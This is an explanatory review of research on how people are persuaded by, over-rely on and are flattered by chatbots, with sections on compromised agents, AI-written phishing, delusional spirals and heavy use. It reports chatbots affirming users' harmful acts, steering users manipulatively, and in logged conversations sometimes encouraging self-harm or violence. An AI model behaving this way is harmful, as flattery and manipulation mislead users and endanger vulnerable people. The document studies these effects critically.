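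One version of a personality-matched message can also beat another without any benefit from the matching. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write pairs of messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Among 189 readers, matching worked in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. The smartwatch advert for open-minded people called the watch "a timepiece of art", while the one for traditional people listed health data, calls and payments, and readers in general preferred the practical version. When the researchers made all versions cover the same main features, matching effects appeared across several traits and topics. Some tones still suited a product regardless of the reader, such as an outgoing tone for a music festival.

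Tailoring can also backfire. In one of the two studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones.

### Who will change their mind, and what will change it

Carrillo and colleagues tried to predict who would report a change of opinion. To tailor a message, a persuader needs to know which message would change a particular person's mind. The invented figures below show how different these two questions can be.

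| Group | Shift after hearing statistics | Shift after hearing a personal story |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting people | 10 | 10 |
| Wary people | 2 | 2 |
| People who like numbers | 8 | 2 |
| People who like stories | 2 | 8 |

A company that can tell trusting people from wary ones knows who is easier to persuade, but it gains nothing by tailoring its messages, because both messages work equally well within each group. People who like numbers and people who like stories are equally persuadable on average, so a measure of overall persuadability couldn't separate them. Yet if the two groups are the same size, giving each its preferred message raises the average shift from 5 points to 8. Tailoring helps only when there is a statistical interaction between a person's trait and the message, which has the same form as the interaction between a trait and AI use in the earlier formula.

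The gain also depends on sorting people correctly. If the company guesses right 60% of the time, the average shift is

$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5.6$$

which is barely half a point better than sending everyone the same message. Small gains from tailoring are therefore compatible with large differences between people.

The bookshop experiments suggest that people differ in which persuasion tactics work on them, and that these differences last for weeks. Questionnaires detect the differences poorly, but a company can build a persuasion profile from users' behaviour. A companion app that exchanges thousands of messages with someone has many more chances to do this than a researcher with one conversation. The app might learn that one user wants evidence and another can't resist a limited-time offer. Supplying the evidence would be ordinary persuasion, but making the offer would exploit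 a weakness.

Researchers don't yet know how much more persuasive an AI would be if it learned from its failures with each person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies still use generic messages, and the experiments in which language models tailored their messages mostly gave the model a fixed profile instead of letting it learn in this way.

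## Trusting an AI too readily

In the four-week study of Italian adults, people who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion. But trust in AI is often deserved. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked well-being advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit. Nobody has time to verify everything, and someone who follows a system that is usually right will usually do well.

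Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output or action when checking it would have been warranted. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that an answer is wrong, acting on a wrong answer would cost $L$, and a check that reliably finds mistakes costs $c$. Checking is then worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

Trust in an AI is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right on the kind of question being asked, and if it falls when there are signs of error. If a mistake would cost £500 and checking the AI's answer takes £10 worth of time, a 1% chance of error doesn't justify the check, because the expected loss is only £5. But if the answer contradicts the leaflet that came with the product, the chance of error might be 30% and the expected loss £150. Someone who still doesn't check is over-relying on the AI.

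### Four outcomes

Accepting wrong advice may be over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is often called under-reliance. In the invented example below, a woman asks a chatbot 100 tax questions in January and another 100 in June. The chatbot is right 80 times in each month. Whenever she rejects its advice, she ends up with a right answer if the advice was wrong and a wrong answer if it was right.

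| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 72 | 79 |
| Rejects right advice | 8 | 1 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 5 | 18 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 15 | 2 |
| **Advice accepted** | **77** | **97** |
| **Correct final answers** | **87** | **81** |

By June she trusts the chatbot more and gets fewer answers right, although the chatbot hasn't changed. She is worse off only if the six extra mistakes outweigh the time she saves.

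Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, produced a more extreme case in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and used a chatbot that almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. These are the results from one experiment, for people with no money at stake:

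| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence rating | 29.6 | 75.9 |

When people gained or lost ten cents per answer, they consulted the AI slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. People without AI got 33% right with the same incentive.

Participants didn't know that this chatbot was bad at questions about films. Three leading models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, so deferring to an AI about films might be sensible outside the experiment. But the effect of ten cents suggests that participants had doubts they could have acted on.

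People also disregard good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. On their own, the three chatbots tested, which are now old, named at least one relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with participants, who often left out important symptoms, they did so about 66% to 73% of the time. The participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their own answers. People who instead used a search engine or whatever else they normally would named relevant conditions more often and judged urgency about equally well.

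About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those that participants listed. Participants therefore seem to have done little to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Telling them to trust the chatbots more, or less, would not have solved that problem.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while solving a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Accurate advice raised people's scores, and faulty advice pushed them below the scores of people working without AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and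 Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when an AI's answer replaces a person's judgement instead of informing it.

Knowing that advice comes from an AI can be enough to make people rely on it too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which people making risky decisions did this even when the advice conflicted with other information or their own interests.

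Fluent language can also mislead people, because a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that trust in chatbots often depends more on fluency, apparent authority and human-like presentation than on accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was no longer involved.

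When an AI succeeds repeatedly, people have less reason to check its work. Checking less is sensible if they count its successes correctly, but a person who doesn't check will count an undetected mistake as another success. Their trust can then keep rising without good evidence. By contrast, the quiz takers who grew warier of Claude had seen it fail.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Over the five days, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it had personal information about them. This is consistent with trust growing through exposure, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot and did not measure whether the advice deserved more trust by the fifth day.

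### When an agent works against its user

Another reason people don't check an AI agent's work is that they are concentrating on getting the task done. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people would notice that an agent had been turned against them. The 303 participants were mostly young and highly educated, and about half used language models every day. Each completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, with an agent the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards they answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

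Among people who had seen only a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder on screen and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted them. These may be percentages of tasks rather than people, because Li and colleagues elsewhere report that 85 participants, or 28%, noticed something. Both counts are generous because they include people who answered "unsure". All the participants worked with compromised agents, so we don't know how many would have reported something odd about an uncompromised one.

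From participants' comments, the researchers identified six patterns of thought that they link with not noticing:

| Pattern | What people did |
|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrated on finishing and paid no attention to security |
| Partial verification | Checked the first few results and trusted the rest |
| Utility override | Set doubts aside because the agent was so useful |
| Transparency preference | Took a security warning as a sign of a trustworthy system |
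| Algorithmic adherence | Assumed that an agent that performs well is also safe |
| Vigilance degradation | Checked less after good experiences |

The patterns are plausible, and some would reinforce each other. For instance, someone impressed by an agent's speed may check only its first few results, find them correct, and check even less next time. But comments collected afterwards can't prove that these thoughts caused anyone to miss the problem.

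People who noticed had started with somewhat lower trust in AI, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96 for the others. They were also more likely to have had a bad experience with AI (81% against 65%). The result for trust is fragile, because in another of the researchers' analyses, people with low and high initial trust noticed equally often, at about 8%. People with low trust *during* the task noticed far more often than those with high trust (23% against 7%), but spotting something wrong would lower a person's trust. The bad experiences came before the study, so noticing couldn't have caused them, though people who are good at spotting errors will also have more bad experiences to remember.

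In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. Four in five flagged none of the manipulative replies. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's steering and less likely to report noticing it. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so the experiment has the same timing problem.

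In the agent study, about three-quarters of participants thought they could spot problems with an AI, but the more confident ones noticed problems no more often than the rest.

### Following advice about one's own life

The most direct evidence that people act on an AI's personal advice comes from a UK AI Security Institute trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 UK residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a randomly assigned topic, either a personal matter (health, work or relationships) or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the personal-matter group said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a larger version of the trial, with 6,474 people, in which up to 79% followed the advice.

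Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% followed it even when its suggestions were hard to reverse or had serious consequences. Luettgau and colleagues regard this as a sign of poor calibration, because people should be more careful when more is at stake.

That may be too harsh. Only about one chatbot message in a thousand was potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them, so most people who followed the advice got safe advice. They may also have checked it with a friend or doctor first. The trial didn't include a human adviser, so we can't tell whether people follow an AI's advice more readily than a person's, and it relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. It does show that one short conversation can influence what people say they did weeks later, which would matter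 a great deal if the advice were bad.

The advice didn't make people measurably happier than talking about hobbies did. Those who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

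A month-long trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also found no benefit. People who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Neither trial shows that advice is useless, because a good suggestion about back pain might help someone's back without changing their answers to a general well-being questionnaire.

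People who follow an AI's advice on relationships won't necessarily accept anything it suggests. At the end of the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues had the chatbot propose new uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and told participants that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. People whose chatbot had personal information accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that wouldn't show that they trusted it too much.

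More worryingly, after five days, participants in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If that happens outside experiments, people could lose one of the easiest ways to find out that a chatbot is wrong.

### Scams written by AI

A scam depends on the victim trusting the message, whoever or whatever wrote it. AI can remove some of the signs that would have made the victim suspicious, such as clumsy wording or a generic greeting. Researchers usually test this with phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or reveal information.

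In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated either AI-written phishing emails based on public social media data or phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants knew a moderate amount about phishing but still found the AI-written emails realistic and less suspicious than the others. Among 35 AI-written emails, the more personalised ones tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49), as did those with more credible senders (−0.44).

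This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship, because a human fraudster who had studied the same social media posts might have written equally convincing emails. The practical difference is probably that AI makes it cheap to personalise emails for thousands of people. Participants were also rating emails, and someone who finds an email believable may still not click on a link in it.

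*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) measured whether volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing emails. The researchers recruited 108 people through two organisations for older people in California, told them only that the study was about their behaviour with emails, and sent each one to three phishing emails. Some clicked, and immediately saw a page explaining that the email was part of a study.

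The experiment shows that such emails can deceive older people, but not that age made them more vulnerable. To test that, researchers would need to send the same emails to younger adults. They would also need to send both groups emails written by people, to find out whether age makes more difference when an AI is the author. Clicking a link also doesn't always lead to losing money, because some people who click will become suspicious at the next page.

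### An index that predicts itself

Sending people fake scams is difficult and ethically delicate, so it is tempting to ask them about their habits instead. Oluwasanya (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, surveyed 31 professionals, nearly all from Nigeria and most of them living in the UK or the United States. The survey addresses a neglected group, but its main results follow largely from how Oluwasanya built the index of vulnerability. A person's score was higher if they:

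- worried about scams;
- had recently been the target of one;
- had little confidence in their ability to recognise AI-generated content; and
- put little effort into verifying suspicious messages.

Oluwasanya then used a statistical model to predict the index from several survey answers, including the last three items on this list. The model explained 88% of the variation in the index, and all three items were significant predictors. But these items were already part of the index, so they would be expected to predict it even if it had nothing to do with being deceived. If four components vary equally and independently, any three of them will explain exactly 75% of the variation in their total.

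The index also relies on assumptions that a study would need to test. It treats confidence as protection, but confident people in the agent study noticed no more than others. In the film experiments, access to a bad chatbot made people more confident and less accurate. The index also counts being targeted as a sign of vulnerability, but a fraudster may simply have bought a list of phone numbers. Someone who worries about scams might be more careful and so harder to deceive.

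The survey found no significant link between vulnerability and sending money abroad, but it was so small that it could easily have missed one. Testing the index would require an outcome the index doesn't include, such as whether people can tell real messages from AI-written fakes, or whether they later lose money to a scam.

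## The wish to be agreed with

People are less inclined to check an answer they were hoping for. Chatbots often give that answer because training on human approval makes them prone to sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery.

Kind replies are easy to confuse with sycophantic ones. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has banned his sister from his wedding because she forgot his birthday, and asks whether he was right.

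| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Empathy | "It hurts when someone close to you forgets." |
| Politeness | "I may not know the whole story, but this seems too harsh." |
| Encouragement | "Ringing her will be awkward, but you can still put this right." |
| Sycophancy | "You were right to stand up for yourself. She doesn't deserve to be there." |

The empathetic reply acknowledges his feelings without endorsing the ban, the polite one softens a disagreement, and the encouraging one helps him do something difficult. Only the sycophantic reply approves of what he did. Approval isn't always sycophantic, since he might have been right if his sister had stolen his savings. One test is to have his sister describe the quarrel to the same chatbot. If it tells her that she is right too, neither of them can use its approval to judge who is right.

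A chatbot's enthusiasm is a poor guide to its sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. Their ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness, but by only 0.46 for excitement.

### Why people welcome agreement

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A chatbot can reinforce it without flattering anyone or stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Someone who suspects that the numbers must rise by two learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, but 14, 2, 96 shows that the guess was too narrow. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the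 rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to provide confirming examples.

People also want approval. They like to think of themselves as generous and moral, and they seek out company that supports this view. A sycophantic chatbot offers this support at any hour without asking them to change.

Flattery works better if it seems impartial. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people judge algorithms to be fairer when the outcome favours them. In the paper's experiments, participants often called a flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the 2025 preprint, they were about equally likely to describe a critical chatbot this way. So flattery may not make a chatbot seem more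 objective, but people don't seem to consider it less objective for taking their side.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared replies from 11 language models with human judgements. They used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. In one exchange described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply said visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

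On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters, although the readers had supported none of them. They endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

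The advice figures count only replies that took a clear side, which the median model did on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The Reddit figure is hard to interpret because the models had to give a one-word verdict, and a coin toss would also have cleared half the posters. To distinguish flattery from poor judgement, researchers would need to know how often the same models blamed posters whom readers considered innocent.

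Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which included the newer GPT-5.2, found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

To test how this agreement affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

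The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying stated source (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
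| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, approval raised their sense of being right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of people's messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

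The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People may therefore have become surer of themselves without learning anything new about the quarrel, which makes the influence look more like manipulation than rational persuasion.

The main weakness of the experiments is that nobody received neutral advice, so we can't tell how much of each difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered including a neutral reply, but found that readers often took it as approval.

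This matters most for the real conflicts, where nobody knew who had been in the wrong. A chatbot told to condemn whatever the user did will do so regardless of the facts, just like one told to praise it, and some people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. In the imagined conflicts, there was at least a human consensus that the person was at fault. All three experiments measured intentions, so we don't know who later apologised or went back to the chatbot.

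*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supplies the missing comparison by testing a sycophantic AI against a neutral one that presents several points of view. Two of its studies add a third AI that challenges the user, to separate the effects of affirmation from those of criticism.

### Whether any trait protected people

Cheng and colleagues checked age, sex, personality, familiarity with AI and other characteristics, and found none that protected people from the effects of sycophancy. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to people's judgements of the conflict. People trusted the same reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

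In one experiment, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In another, it made people with a favourable attitude to AI feel more in the right than it did others. The first finding is weak evidence of a lasting vulnerability, though, because people rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their results show that the effect isn't confined to people with mental health problems, but it may not be equally strong in everyone. Trials of this size could have missed a moderate difference between, say, anxious and calm people.

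### A belief that grows in conversation

The experiments tested a single reply or a short chat. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe what might happen over a longer period. The title refers to an old psychiatric term for two people who share and strengthen the same delusion. They call the process "bidirectional belief amplification", and it works like this:

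1. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are plotting against him.
2. The model bases its reply on the conversation so far, which now includes the suspicion. Because of its training, it tends to agree.
3. The user takes the fluent, confident reply as independent support and becomes surer.
4. His next message states the suspicion more strongly and with more detail.
5. That message becomes part of the conversation, and the next reply supports him more strongly still.

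Bayes' rule gives a simple numerical version. Suppose the user is initially 20% sure of the plot, so his odds are 0.25. After each reply, he multiplies his odds by a number that reflects how strongly the reply seems to support him. If $p$ is his current confidence and a surer user gets a more emphatic reply, we might have

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1 + 2p)$$

| Replies received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
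|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's confidence | 20% | 26% | 35% | 47% | 64% | 80% | 91% |

The first reply multiplies his odds by 1.4 and the sixth by 2.6. If every reply had been only as supportive as the first, he would have reached 65%. The feedback accounts for the rest of the increase. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not there was a plot, its replies were not evidence, and he should have stayed at 20%.

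The example also suggests how vulnerability and isolation might matter. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis often form confident beliefs from little evidence. If the user gave the replies more weight, so that the multiplier was $1 + 4p$, he would reach 92% after only four replies. Now suppose he tells a friend after the sixth reply and the friend doesn't believe him, a reaction ten times as likely if there is no plot as if there is one. His confidence should fall from 91% to about 51%, a correction he would miss if he had stopped seeing friends.

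The user in this example mistakenly treats automatic agreement as evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become dangerously confident in a false belief. This could still happen when the chatbot invented no false claims, and when the user knew it might be sycophantic. The model shows that careful reasoning does not guarantee protection, but it does not measure how often real conversations go this way.

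Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. They varied how paranoid the simulated users were and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

The simulations show that a language model's replies can become more paranoid in response to the messages it receives, but not that a person would react as the simulated user did. The simulated user was also a model trained to be agreeable, and that training alone might have made its replies more like the chatbot's. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's character, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated users limits what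 the study can reveal about human thought, and they describe much of their proposal as speculative.

### From false beliefs to delusions

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also include hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning. "AI psychosis" is a journalistic label, not a diagnosis, for cases in which people develop such symptoms while using a chatbot heavily. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that nobody knows what most people in the reported cases were suffering from. It also objects to the comparison with folie à deux, because the chatbot isn't ill.

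The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, whose story The New York Times reported in August 2025. Over three weeks of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it dozens of times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He finally consulted Google's Gemini, whose sceptical answer helped to change his mind. His case closely resembles the feedback loop, including the outside correction. But the belief may not have been a delusion in the strict sense, since he gave it up when he met good evidence against it.

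*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the people came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. An AI model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

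At least 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by calling an idea the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. The total also includes messages that summarised what the user had said to show understanding (36.3% of the chatbots' messages). Good therapists do this too, so the total probably overstates the amount of flattery.

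Some replies were dangerous. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 messages were about violence towards others. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although elsewhere the paper gives the second figure as 17%.

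The logs are the most detailed record of what happens in severe cases, but they can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues excluded people whose logs contained no sign of delusions, and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If those users received just as much flattery, flattery wouldn't explain why only some people became deluded. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Moore says cautiously that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," delusional spirals.

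### Cause, amplifier or theme

Chatbots might cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness or predisposition, or supply only the theme of delusions that would have developed anyway, as radio and the internet did.

AI sometimes supplies the theme of a delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that people with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their delusions for more than a century. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so the idea of AI seems to have been enough to supply the theme in these cases.

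They found another 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The researchers judged the chatbot's main role from the doctors' notes:

| Role | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplified symptoms that were already present | 18 |
| Became the object of a delusion | 6 |
| Set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but few of the group had previously been healthy. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. A first episode of psychosis is often not a person's first mental health problem. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the study, suggested in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are desperate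 to understand what is happening to them.

A Danish study also found cases of psychiatric patients getting worse. It covered about 54,000 patients, according to Futurism. PsyPost reports that 126 patients' notes mentioned chatbots, and that researchers identified possible harm in 38 of these patients, including worse delusions in 11. Both studies could count only what doctors had written down, so they must have missed patients nobody asked about AI. They also relied on researchers' judgements about what had made a patient worse.

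Individual cases show why those judgements are difficult. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after he was diagnosed with psychosis. His symptoms had barely improved after six weeks of treatment. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, or his symptoms may have drawn him to it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose mania was due to drugs. A chatbot still appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it could have done harm without causing the illness.

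*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) presents the strongest case for new psychosis. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks. He came to believe he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

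Even in this case, the heavy use may instead have been an early symptom of mania, which often begins in early adulthood and makes people more active and talkative. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that she had been short of sleep, which can itself contribute to psychosis.

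If chatbots often made healthy people psychotic, hospitals would probably have noticed. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. His experience is evidence against a large effect, though a small one could easily go unnoticed in a single clinic.

At least for the most serious reported cases, the evidence fits the explanation that chatbots worsened existing psychosis better than it fits the others. The mechanism is plausible, and most of the Vanderbilt patients already had symptoms. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* also reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to messages typical of psychosis. Still, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the research, is right that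 the available evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Delusions about AI would become more common under all three explanations, so counting them won't show which explanation is right. The explanations make different predictions about who falls ill and when.

| If chatbots... | People with no sign of risk | People already ill or at risk |
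|---|---|---|
| Cause new psychosis | More of them fall ill | May also fall ill more often |
| Worsen a disposition | Little change | Earlier, longer or more frequent episodes |
| Supply only the theme | No change | Same illness, with AI in the delusions |

Dated chat logs, linked to medical records and relatives' accounts, could show whether sleeplessness and odd beliefs began before or after heavy use. If these symptoms usually came first, chatbots would be unlikely to be the original cause, though they could still have made the symptoms worse. Researchers would need the same information about heavy users who stayed well. Even then, it would be hard to tell a new illness from one the person was already disposed to, because many people show no sign of a disposition until they fall ill.

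Sudden changes to a chatbot offer another way to test whether sycophancy worsens psychosis. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If sycophancy does worsen psychosis, relapses should have risen and fallen with such changes more among patients who used ChatGPT than among those who didn't. That update lasted only a few days, so researchers would need to study longer-lasting changes. They would also need records of which model each patient used.

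A randomised trial could be ethical if it tried to make chatbots safer. Researchers could recruit patients with early psychosis who already use chatbots and give half of these patients a version that gently questions unlikely beliefs, while the others keep their usual one. Fewer relapses in the first group would be good evidence that ordinary chatbots make the illness worse. The trial wouldn't show whether chatbots also cause psychosis in healthy people, which is probably too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

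## Habit, loss of self-control and addiction

Several people in the psychosis cases had used a chatbot intensely for weeks, but hours of use alone don't show addiction or any other problem. Frequent use means only that someone spends a lot of time on a product, sends many messages or visits often. A habit is behaviour that a familiar cue triggers automatically, with little intention. People have a self-control problem if they use a product more than they planned or wanted to beforehand. People with a behavioural addiction have lost control over an activity and continue it despite serious harm or impairment. Researchers also write about "problematic use", a loose label for excessive or harmful use that may fall short of addiction.

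### Three regular users

A programmer works with an AI coding agent for eight hours a day. She stops at six and doesn't think about it at weekends. If the service fails, she is annoyed, as anyone is when a tool they need breaks. Her use is frequent, and parts of it are probably habitual, such as pasting in every error message before reading it. But she doesn't use the agent more than she means to, and using it isn't harming her life.

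A man who opens a companion app whenever he sits down on the bus, often without noticing until it is open, has a habit. The habit is also a self-control problem if he had meant to read a book, but not if he is content to chat for ten minutes.

A student talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. most nights. She has missed two exams and has deleted the app four times, reinstalling it within a day each time. She has a self-control problem and may have an addiction. Before diagnosing addiction, a psychiatrist would ask how long this has gone on and whether depression or mania explains it better.

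The programmer spends the most time with AI but has the fewest problems, so a study that measured only hours would wrongly rank her as the worst off of the three.

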